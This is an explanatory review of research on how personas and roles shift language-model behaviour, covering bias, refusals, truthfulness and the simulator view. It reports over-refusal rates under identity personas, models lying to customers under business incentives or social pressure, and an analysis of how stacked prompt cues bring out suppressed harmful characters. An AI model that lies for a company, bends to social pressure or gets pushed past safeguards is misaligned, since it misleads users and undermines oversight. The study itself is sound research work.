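Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of such caution in *No for Some, Yes for Others*. They gave 16 open models 15 personas and asked them to classify texts by logical relation, politeness or offensiveness. Llama-2-13B refused 87% of the offensiveness questions with a persona, but would have refused about 75% without one. On the two sensitive tasks, several Llama models refused 48% of the time as a Black person and 41% as a white person. The high rate for the white persona is better explained by caution about any mention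 of race than by prejudice against Black people.

Post-training does not affect all identities alike. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after post-training by changing one attribute of a persona at a time and measuring how far the model's choice between two answers moved. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but differences between genders shrank in all three kinds of task. The questions concerned opinions, decisions and social judgments, so the result doesn't show whether the model became more or less prejudiced. It suggests that training can make a model more responsive to personas in general but less responsive to gender, which developers may watch closely.

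### Has the effect shrunk?

Most of the newer models refuse much less often. On the logic task, Llama-2-13B refused 12.56% of questions with a persona and Llama-3.2-3B refused none. The Qwen2.5 models hardly refused anything. Gemma was an exception. Its second-generation 9B model refused 13% of the offensiveness questions, compared with 0.2% for the first-generation 7B model. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas, because the choice of model and task often mattered more.

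Accuracy shows a similar trend. *DIF* (Yin and Huang, 2025) tested eight open models on 1,000 school maths questions under 22 American identities. Llama-3.2-3B got 165 right as a physically disabled American, compared with 302 when the prompt named no such identity. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B got 597 either way. The disabled persona lowered Mistral-7B's score by 40 and changed the other five models' scores by at most ten. Across all identities, the average deviation was about 11% in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.7% in Llama-3.3-70B.

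Prejudice alone probably doesn't explain the result for Llama-3.2-3B. If the questions had the usual four options, guessing would give about 250 correct answers, so a score of 165 suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. It also got only 210 right as an Asian American and 214 as a Jewish American, contrary to common stereotypes about mathematical ability.

Yin and Huang replaced the identities with random strings to check whether any unfamiliar word would have the same effect. Real identities changed accuracy significantly more than the strings did in four of the eight models, including Llama-3.3-70B. So the content of the identity still matters in a larger model, but the effect is very small.

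Scores still drop sharply in some tasks where a model has to act over several steps. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B on household planning, online shopping, database queries, computer commands and a card game. In the card game, DeepSeek's score fell from 71.2% to 45.0% when its persona was from Africa. But Qwen's fell from 61.7% to 37.9% when its persona was white, and among personas defined by origin, GPT-4o-mini did worst with the one from America. Scores on the database and computer tasks mostly changed by only a few points.

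Cao and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of stereotypes. Some of the results fit that interpretation, such as GPT-4o-mini doing worse at household tasks when given a male persona, but the card game results don't. The experiment also had no neutral persona. Its baseline left out the entire opening exchange that assigned the role, so some of the drop in performance could come from having any such exchange in the prompt.

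Irrelevant details in a persona can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models personas that consisted only of a name or a favourite colour. In the worst cases, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. Prejudice is not a plausible explanation for a drop caused by a favourite colour. A drop under an ethnic or religious persona is therefore weak evidence of prejudice unless it is clearly larger than the drop from an irrelevant detail, or follows a pattern that a stereotype would predict.

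The pattern can be unreliable. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested 41 personas on five small open models, using 48 combinations of wording, question format and temperature (which controls how random the output is). The best and worst personas differed between a stable combination and an unstable one. Short persona instructions gave the steadiest results, while instructions that invoked a persona's knowledge or the nature of its identity, as Gupta's did, were among the least steady. A ranking of identities that reverses when a researcher rewords the question is weak evidence of an underlying prejudice in the model.

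The choice of identity also made little difference on factual questions about Igbo culture. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested ten persona conditions and found differences of at most 0.8 points between them in frontier models. Using a persona at all had larger effects in some other models, but not in a consistent direction. Llama 3.1 8B gained 10.4 points, while GPT-OSS 20B lost 8.5, partly because it returned many empty answers.

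The large drop in exam performance therefore seems to have mostly disappeared from larger models. These retests mainly cover open or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, so we can't be sure the same is true of the strongest current models.

### Social judgments

A model that no longer fails exams when it plays a disabled person may still treat identities differently when it decides whom to help or believe. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) had pairs of AI agents discuss science problems and contested claims. They wrote the agents' opening answers in advance and changed only the persona label, so differences in trust could not come from the quality of the opening arguments. The gap between the most and least trusted identity averaged 6.7 percentage points across three models.

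However, the agents trusted men and white people less. In the debates, GPT-4o agents accepted a white persona's arguments 66.4% of the time, at least 9.9 percentage points below the rate for any other race. Nobody requested this unequal treatment, but it doesn't simply copy the traditional racial hierarchy. Li and colleagues compare it to public distrust of elites. Overcorrection in post-training could also explain it, but they did not test that.

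The gap between a model's statements and its actions also persists in at least one newer model. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) simulated GPT-4o agents making decisions in an emergency. The agents showed no gender or racial bias when they had no personas, or had personas unrelated to the emergency. Disparities appeared when GPT-4o first wrote a situation-specific statement for each persona.

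Questionnaires can give more reassuring results. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) collected 5,750 responses to a questionnaire about gender and sex diversity from each of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using male and female personas of five ethnicities, and found almost no significant differences between personas. The bias may have gone, but the questionnaire may also have missed it, since ChatGPT-3.5 gave unprejudiced answers too when Gupta and colleagues asked for its opinion. Results also differ between models. In *Invisible Influences* (2026), personas changed measured bias most in GPT-4o, while DeepSeek-R1 dampened it.

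Information about a user's identity can also influence a model's answers. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found that demographic details leaked into Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-OSS-120B's answers to programming requests, for example as references to nationality. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that user profiles and stored memories made 13 models bring up irrelevant personal information more often.

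### Real people or caricatures?

When a persona expresses a prejudice or plays down its own abilities, the model could be accurately imitating some real people. Testing this requires comparing the output with what members of the group say. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imagined members of various groups, then looked for the words that distinguished those descriptions from descriptions of socially dominant groups. The models' descriptions contained more stereotypes than human responses to the same prompts.

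A nurse and a farmer should sound different when they discuss their work, so a distinctive portrait isn't necessarily a caricature. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) therefore defines caricature by two conditions. The persona's text must be distinguishable from the model's default text (individuation), and it must amplify features associated with the persona at the expense of the topic (exaggeration). A simulated disabled person who brings up disability in every answer about cooking would meet both conditions. GPT-4 was especially prone to caricature when it simulated political or marginalised groups and when the topic was general and uncontroversial.

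The most direct comparison with real people is in Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024). They ran studies with 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then had four models take on the same identities and checked which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more.

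When asked what it is like to have a given identity, personas with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures of similarity for each of four models). The count was 16 of 24 for non-binary personas and 23 of 24 for white personas. On questions where identity was relevant but not the subject, such as immigration policy, the counts were 27 of 48 for personas with impaired vision, 32 of 48 for non-binary personas and 15 of 48 for white personas. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". In tasks such as labelling toxic messages, the personas made little difference and the effect disappeared.

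Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace the problem to the training text. People seldom state their identity when they write about other things, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from outsiders writing about blind people. A model trained on such text will associate the phrase with what those outsiders say. This would also explain why ChatGPT's disabled persona talked so much about what it could not do. Its refusals reflected an assumption about disabled people that the model had learned.

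Outsiders' views of a group can be accurate, and a difference between groups isn't always a stereotype. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4, Gemini-2.5 and other models filled in questionnaires as disabled people and reported less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life. These answers could reflect real disadvantages. To call them prejudiced, one would need to show that the models exaggerated the differences or assumed that an average was true of everyone in the group.

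Applying one answer to everyone is what Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson call flattening. They blame the training objective, cross-entropy, because it rewards a model for predicting likely text. This explanation is incomplete. Suppose 70% of a group supports a policy and a model gives probability p to support. Its average loss is

L(p) = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7, not at p = 1. Cross-entropy therefore rewards a model for reproducing the disagreement. Flattening could instead come from post-training, which all four models had gone through, or from sampling that favours the likeliest words. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied, but did not fully restore the variety among real people.

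Models that react more strongly to personas aren't necessarily more accurate either. Zhou and colleagues found that the more responsive version of a model sometimes matched human survey answers less well. Adjusting the temperature removed most of this disadvantage, but the models still put some groups in the wrong order. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), the persona matching a demographic group did not always predict that group's answers best.

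Names work somewhat better than labels. When Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson replaced "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers of Black personas often moved closer to those of Black participants, though a gap remained. Authors' names often appear beside their own writing, so a name may be more likely than a label to lead a model to what members of a group have written rather than what others have written about them.

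## Do roles and cues about an author make a model less truthful?

The name, vocabulary, tone and earlier claims in a text are clues to who wrote it, and a reader can use them to guess whether the next claim will be true. Joshi and colleagues proposed that language models learn to do something similar during pretraining. If so, a question phrased like a post on a conspiracy forum could get a less truthful answer than the same question phrased like an encyclopedia entry.

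### Reliable and unreliable authors

Pretraining text contains many contradictory claims. For example, the CDC, the US public health agency, says that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe, while the website InfoWars says that contaminants in them can trigger cancer. Joshi and colleagues suggest that language models learn which kinds of sources make which claims, and answer the way the source they seem to be imitating would. A model that had learned only how often each claim occurs would instead repeat the more common one.

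Their account has two levels. They call each source an agent, and they call a group of agents with similar beliefs and writing habits a persona, which here means a type of author. A persona λ generates agents, and each agent θ generates text x:

θ ~ p(θ | λ),  x ~ p(x | θ).

The BBC and the New York Times might belong to one such group. Grouping matters because no source covers everything. A model that treated every source separately could learn that one is right about vaccines and another about tax law, but it couldn't use this to predict what either would say on a new subject. If reliable sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, the model can use those features to identify them and predict that they will be right about other subjects too.

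Part of their evidence is the classifier that predicted from Alpaca's activations whether the answer it was about to give would be truthful. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions, and an automatic judge labelled Alpaca's answers as truthful or not. The researchers trained the classifier on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, peaked at about 65%, compared with roughly 50% for random guessing. The score was at chance when the classifier used activations from the instruction, which was the same for every question, and rose as Alpaca processed more of the question.

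The classifier also beat chance within five of the six largest topics, which suggests that it wasn't just detecting that Alpaca answers more truthfully on some topics than on others. But the signal was weak. The classifier's accuracy reached about 70%, and always predicting an untruthful answer would have been right about 60% of the time.

Joshi and colleagues next tested whether training a model to answer truthfully on some subjects would make it more truthful on others. They trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The facts were unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't influence personality could not help with a question about the climate. They also trained a version on false answers, and two control versions on ordinary question sets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

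| Training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Another set of misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training on a fifth of the data worked about as well as training on four fifths, which suggests that Alpaca was not learning each correction separately. Alpaca also became more truthful in categories the researchers had left out of training. They conclude that training moved the model towards a truthful type of author that it already represented.

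The researchers point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so part of the gain could come from the model simply learning to contradict the question. This would help in the held-out categories, but probably less on a different test. On the other set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score by only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10 on each figure. The drop after training on false answers was 23.5 points, which is too large to be noise. The evidence that untruthfulness spreads is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

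### The arithmetic experiment

Researchers can't easily change who wrote what on the internet, so Joshi and colleagues built a small artificial version. They invented several arithmetic symbols, each with a true and a false meaning. Suppose ★ truly means addition, but unreliable authors use it for subtraction. A reliable author A will usually write "A | 3 ★ 2 = 5", and an unreliable author C will usually write "C | 3 ★ 2 = 1". Reliable authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time and unreliable ones at most 20%. The researchers trained a four-layer network from scratch to predict such lines.

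The main test had seven authors and four symbols. In the examples given to the network, authors A, B and C used all four symbols, but the other four authors never used ■. The table shows five of the seven authors.

| Author | ★ | ◆ | ● | ■ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | true | true |
| B | true | true | true | true |
| C | false | false | false | false |
| D | false | false | false | never shown |
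| G | true | true | true | never shown |

The researchers then had the network complete equations in which G and D used ■. It favoured the true meaning for G and the false meaning for D. G's own lines didn't show how G would use ■, so the network must have relied on G's resemblance to the reliable authors.

In a second version, A, B and C were each truthful about only two of the four symbols, with little overlap. Every true meaning still appeared in the data and G's lines were as truthful as before, but the data no longer contained a group of generally reliable authors. The network now tended to give G the *false* meaning of ■. It followed the author most like G, who agreed with G on two symbols but was wrong about ■. G's record of telling the truth led the network to the true meaning only when the training data contained a group of generally reliable authors that G resembled.

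The network also seemed to compute both the true and the false answer before giving one. Just before the network answered for the unreliable author D, a classifier could recover the true answer from its activations 93% of the time and the false answer 96% of the time, compared with 48% and 25% for answers to unrelated operations. If large models work the same way, one that imitates an unreliable author still computes the true answer, and a little training could change which answer it gives. But a four-layer network is much simpler than a modern chat model, and the experiment made the task easier by labelling every line with its author, which a real model usually has to infer from the text.

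### What later work changed

Alpaca was released in 2023 and was weak even by the standards of that time. We can't judge current models by its poor default score on TruthfulQA, and larger models have since done much better on that test. The theory has held up better than the numbers, though one important part of it has changed.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, tested whether a model needs cues of style at all. They trained small networks on pairs of facts, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both facts were true, and otherwise both were random. A network that can tell whether the first fact is true can then predict the second one better. If there are very many possible wrong answers, the average saving in bits is

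H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This is a full bit when half of the pairs are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the networks learned to separate true statements from false ones. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, but began to make this distinction only after about 7,500. The text had no differences in style for them to use, so networks can learn the distinction just from which claims appear together.

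The researchers then looked for the same effect in Llama-3-8B, a model released in 2024. They gave it two true or two false sentences about which language a person speaks, then had it complete a third. The correct answer was 4.55 times less likely after false sentences than after true ones. The model might just have been continuing a pattern of wrong answers, without inferring anything about an author. But when the researchers pushed its activations in the direction that separates true statements from false ones, the correct answer tended to become more likely again, so the model's representation of truth was at least involved.

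It is less clear that real falsehoods cluster as the theory requires. Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events in the same news article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly reports that two events didn't happen could receive two "certain-false" labels and still be truthful.

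Developers can also tell a model the source of a text directly. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put each document's web address at its start during most of pretraining. Prompting the finished model with a suitable address improved its performance and reduced harmful output, as one would expect if the model had learned how writing differs between sources. But training with such labels may also make models worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found using artificial grammars.

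### Believed falsehoods, lies and errors

The authors in this theory mostly believe what they write. Someone who thinks that vaccines cause cancer is wrong but sincere, and a model that imitates them accurately will be wrong in the same way. This differs from lying, as when a salesperson praises a car they know is faulty, and from a model having the facts wrong whatever role it plays.

| Kind of false statement | Example | The model's answer outside the role | What the character knows |
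|---|---|---|---|
| A falsehood the character believes | A medieval astronomer says that the Sun circles the Earth | Correct | The character doesn't know the truth |
| A lie the character tells | A salesperson calls a faulty car reliable | Correct | The character knows the truth |
| An error | A historian gives a wrong date that the model would also give by default | Wrong or inconsistent | The character would be expected to know |

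Asking the model the same question without the role identifies most errors, but it can't distinguish a character's sincere falsehoods from lies, because the model answers correctly outside the role in both cases. To make that distinction possible, the prompt has to establish what the character knows. Historical figures provide good examples of sincere falsehoods, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses them to test whether a model's internal representation of truth changes with the character's beliefs. To study lies, researchers usually put the relevant fact in the prompt and give the character a reason to hide it.

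The difference also matters in training. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. None of the answers was harmful in itself. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated test questions after training on slightly wrong mathematics, and to more than 60% after training on the most blatantly wrong mathematics. It now stated wrong answers, but still gave the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Training on false answers had already made Alpaca less truthful about other subjects, and here it also led to misaligned answers.

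The researchers then planted single false facts about recent events using two sets of training texts. One set came from a model instructed to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. The other described a coherent world in which the fact was true. The second set did less damage for 11 of 12 facts. It left the model closer to believing the falsehood, while the first set left it closer to lying. The sets also differed in wording, so belief may not fully explain the difference in damage. Even so, within each set, the damage was greater for facts where the model's activations still favoured the truth.

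### Roles with a reason to lie

Many jobs give people a motive to deceive without requiring them to. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests small open models in roles of this kind. In one example, the system prompt makes Llama-3.1-8B a Volkswagen salesman, with instructions to do whatever it can to make the sale. When a customer asks whether the company's rigged emissions test was an accident, the model answers yes and attributes the rigging to a software issue. When the prompt asks for honest answers and doesn't mention a salesman, the model answers that it was not an accident.

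The striking contrast could come from either of two changes, since the control removes the role and adds an instruction to be honest. A control with a salesman who has no sales target would have been more informative. The researchers also had GPT-4o write some of the scenarios and asked it to include a very strong incentive to lie. They don't report how often the models lied in these roles, so the study can't show how common the behaviour is.

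They were mainly interested in the model's activations. In each layer, they found the direction that separates true statements from false ones. The direction for honest answers and the direction for instructed lies were nearly parallel in early layers but almost opposite in later ones. A similar change appeared when the model lied because of its role. On questions the model reliably got wrong, the activations did not cleanly separate true from false. This supports treating lies and errors as different things, but it is harder to tell whether such patterns mean that the model believes one thing and says another.

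Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, used 1,500 test cases to measure how often models lie. They define lying as making a statement that differs from what one believes, intending someone to accept it as true. To find a model's belief, they asked it neutral questions and checked that its answers were consistent. To get the statement, they put the model under pressure, for example by giving it a role in which the truth would embarrass an employer. They did not count a lie if the model had no consistent belief or dodged the question.

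All of the leading models the researchers tested lied fairly often. The rate was 63.0% for Grok 2, 53.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 44.5% for GPT-4o and 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When GPT-4o was given ten attempts at each case, it lied at least once in 63.0% of cases. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside the role, whether what it had said was true, its answers matched the benchmark's classification 83.6% of the time.

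Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Part of the decline in honesty arises because weaker models often have no consistent belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out those cases, the correlation with honesty weakened but remained negative. A model that scores better on a test of factual truthfulness may therefore still lie in a role that rewards lying.

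These percentages overstate how often lying would occur in ordinary use. While building the benchmark, the researchers kept only prompts that led a model to respond deceptively, much as Shen and colleagues searched for personas that produced harmful answers. Some prompts are also requests to write disinformation or to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. The prompts avoid words such as "lie", but a request to write propaganda is closer to an order to lie than to an incentive.

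### An incentive compared with an order

The best controlled measurement comes from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which introduces a benchmark called KnownLieBench. The model acts as a customer service agent and can look up the company's policy and the customer's record. A customer might be owed a refund to their card while the company would prefer to keep the money. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model what the customer is entitled to, with no customer or business goal in the prompt. They score only the cases it gets right, so ignorance can't explain a later denial of the refund.

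The researchers ran each case under three kinds of instruction. The first gave the model no conflicting incentive. The second gave it a private business goal, such as keeping costs down, without telling it to deceive anyone. The third told it to deny what the customer was owed and invent an explanation. For nine of the 18 models, the table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model lied, averaged over customers with low, medium and high trust in the company's agent.

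| Model | No conflicting incentive | Business incentive | Order to deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 36.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 12.5 | 87.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 23.8 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.5 | 37.5 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1 | 53.1 | 86.4 |

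The first column of results shows that the job itself does not make models lie. With the incentive added, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of its conversations. MiniMax-M2.7 would lie if ordered to, but rarely did so for the company's benefit. If the test had used only orders, these two models would have looked almost the same.

Some newer models lied more often than older ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash lied three times as often under the incentive as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied more often than DeepSeek-V3.2 (42.1%). Across all 18 models, the average lying rate was about 24% with an incentive and 69% with an order. The prompt with the order also included a deceptive role and worked examples, so the order alone does not account for the whole difference.

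The lies usually involved inventing a company policy. The models lied about as often to trusting customers as to suspicious ones, but among the 11 models that lied most under the incentive, about 18% of lies to suspicious customers succeeded, compared with 58% of lies to trusting ones. The customer was another language model with programmed levels of trust, so we can't infer from these figures how real people would react.

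One weakness is that the advance check covers only the entitlement, so an invented fee or deadline may be a mistake rather than a lie. Such mistakes seem to be rare, since the rate of false claims without an incentive was at most 2.1% in every model with a reported figure. For 15 of the models, the researchers also counted only lies from conversations in which the agent never mentioned what the customer was owed. This stricter count lowered the average rate under the incentive from 21.9% to 14.7%, and the models stayed in broadly the same order. An automatic judge identified the lies, and people rejected 9.3% of those it flagged in a validation sample.

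### Social pressure

A role can also discourage honesty by giving a model a reason not to disagree. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss a promotion, a political endorsement or the submission of a scientific manuscript. At each turn, an agent stated a position in public and also in a response it was told would stay confidential. In some conversations, one agent had a reason to please the other, such as a debt to a sponsor or a grant application that depended on the other's goodwill, but no prompt told it to agree.

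The agent's public and confidential positions differed 2.8% of the time without this extra pressure and 39.9% of the time with it. Extra background that supported the agent's own position lowered the rate to 0.5%, so a longer or more detailed prompt can't explain the increase. In one conversation about a promotion, the agent said confidentially that it had sided with the committee to respect its sponsor's influence, although the evidence for the promotion was still insufficient.

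Not all of these differences are lies. Whether to promote someone is a matter of judgement, and a person may support a colleague's decision in public while having doubts about it. The confidential answer isn't necessarily what the model believes, since an instruction to speak off the record may lead it to play a more candid character. But that instruction was also present when the rate was 2.8%, so it can't explain the rise to 39.9%.

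The models again varied widely. Under pressure, public and confidential positions differed in about 9% of Claude Opus 4.6's turns and more than 90% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. They differed in between 60% and 67% of GPT-5.4's turns, depending on whether the pressure came from past or future favours. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model from the same generation, never lied for the company's benefit in KnownLieBench. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini are different models, but the contrast suggests that a model can avoid lying for a company's benefit and still give way to social pressure.

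## Why would naming a character change so much?

Telling a model in a few words to speak like Muhammad Ali can change its vocabulary, opinions and readiness to insult people. The best-developed explanation is the simulated-characters view, in which a model learns many characters from its training text, including the default assistant, and the context selects which one it plays. A name has a large effect because it is strong evidence about who is writing.

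### What a text predictor learns about authors

The forum essay *LLMs Roleplay Characters* gives the example of continuing an office memo that moves a board meeting to Thursday and asks people to bring questions about the marketing spend. You could guess that the writer is an executive's assistant who wants a short meeting and perhaps suspects a problem with the marketing budget. Each guess makes some continuations more likely than others, so a model that learns to make such guesses predicts text better.

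Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, A, a third believed a different set, B, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. Each article had one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 articles, then had it write new ones. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed everything. Although the encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent, the network had learned to write each article as a single kind of author would.

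Nobody had given the network names, labels or instructions, but its activations also encoded the author's type. Early in an article, a simple classifier could use them to identify that type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activations of A articles, it wrote A statements 89% of the time.

Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit came to track whether the writer liked the product, and it could classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

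Beliefs also tend to come in groups. To continue a sentence offering evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model has to predict what else a person with that belief would think, even if almost nobody in its training text believes it. Andreas concludes that it makes little sense to ask what a language model as a whole believes, because the beliefs belong to the writers it models.

### From simulators to the persona selection model

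The idea reached a wider audience through *Simulators*, a 2022 online essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. It calls the language model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. A simulacrum can pursue a goal even if the simulator has none. *Janus Simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, applies this distinction to ChatGPT. It argues that punishing a model for simulating bad characters makes it simulate good ones instead, and that the helpful assistant is as much a simulation as Darth Vader.

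Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chat model to a performer in improvised theatre. An actor with a script knows the character in advance, but a model begins with a range of characters that fit the prompt and narrows that range as the conversation continues. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chat model can answer each question without having picked one. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

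This would explain how a user can change a model's character by accident. The developer's prompt describes the character only briefly, and every later message adds to the description or contradicts it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for others. Shanahan and colleagues point out that rejected lovers and rogue computers are familiar characters in fiction. They accept that such behaviour shows a base model can produce nasty characters, but deny that it reveals an entity with its own agenda.

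In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that a capable model must model the surrounding world rather than simulate just one author at a time. What people write depends on their circumstances, so a model that represented only authors would predict badly. They treat a prompt as an observation from which the model infers what that world is like. Given a prompt in which Evan Hubinger is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area, a model might infer that he wants to go home to his family. A model with the information that he grew up there might treat an earthquake as a more likely reason. The effect of a cue therefore depends on the information the model already has. Hubinger and colleagues were less sure that this account still applied to models trained with human feedback.

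Marks, Lindsey and Olah address that later training, or post-training, in their 2026 essay on the persona selection model. They don't claim that the general idea is new, but they name it and apply it systematically. On their account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. For example, they cite an experiment in which a model trained to use archaic bird names also said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Someone who used those names would most likely have lived in the nineteenth century, so the model took on that person's other beliefs. Post-training can also teach new skills, such as the format for calling a software tool, but the model then represents them as things the character can do.

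### A sum over characters

The view can be written as a formula. If k stands for a character,

P(text | context) = Σ P(k | context) · P(text | k, context),

where the sum runs over all the characters the model can represent. The first factor is the probability that this character is the one writing, given the context. The second is the probability that the character would write this text. *R²A* (2026) calls the two factors persona selection and persona realization, and stresses that they need not be separate parts of the network. A model can also do well at one and badly at the other. The models that turned subtle villains into shouting bullies had picked roughly the right character and played it poorly.

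Cues in the context change the first factor. By Bayes' rule, a cue multiplies the odds on a character by how much more likely the cue is if that character is writing than if another is. Suppose, for illustration, that a vicious character starts at odds of 1 to 999 and that each cue is ten times as likely under it as under the alternatives. The table shows the resulting probability of the vicious character, both with those starting odds and after post-training has cut its starting probability to one in a million.

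| Number of cues | Starting odds of 1 to 999 | Starting probability of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 91% | 1% |
| 5 | 99% | 9% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 50% |

Three cues multiply the odds by 1,000, which brings the original character to about 50% but the suppressed character to only 0.1%. The suppressed character needs six cues to reach 50%. A name can have the same effect as several ordinary cues. In a transcript, the words after "Richard Nixon:" are nearly always Nixon's, so this two-word label might favour Nixon over other speakers by a factor of thousands or millions.

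The example also shows the difference between suppressing a character and removing it. Cutting the starting odds a thousandfold makes a large difference in ordinary use, but someone who wants the character needs only three more cues to offset it. If the starting probability were zero, no number of cues would raise it. Training could also leave the model unable to write as the character even when the context calls for it, which would change the second factor. Tests of default behaviour can't distinguish these cases, because a character with a one-in-a-million probability would appear about once in a million conversations. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) makes the same distinction and sets the stricter goal of making a persona hard to bring out even when a prompt explicitly requests it.

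Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a general version of this result. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one with starting probability α. If each sentence of a prompt favours the ill-behaved component by at least β on average, on a logarithmic scale, the number of sentences needed to bring it out is roughly

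(1/β) · log(1/α),

plus a term that depends on how closely the model has to match that component. Because the formula contains the logarithm of α, even a very small starting probability gives limited protection. For behaviours such as disagreeableness in Llama models, they estimate log(1/α) at between 18 and 30, or a starting probability between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. In their test of a chat version of Llama 2, about three sentences were nevertheless enough.

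Common safeguards lengthen the prompt needed to bring out bad behaviour but don't make such behaviour impossible. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour adds sentences to the required prompt in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user has to outweigh those too. Generating n answers and choosing the best adds only a term proportional to log n to the required length.

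Post-training may even make each cue more powerful. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in its base model, possibly because training pushes good and bad behaviour further apart, so a little bad behaviour becomes a clearer sign of which kind of character is writing. In the illustrative example, if post-training cut the starting probability to one in a million but made each cue 100 times more likely under the vicious character, instead of ten times, three cues would again be enough. Wolf and colleagues treat this as a conjecture because they could not extract the components from a real model and used a separately trained, badly behaved copy as a stand-in.

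Their proof also assumes that the ill-behaved component behaves badly after every possible prompt, which few characters would do. Even a vicious person can give correct directions to the station, and a model playing one might do the same.

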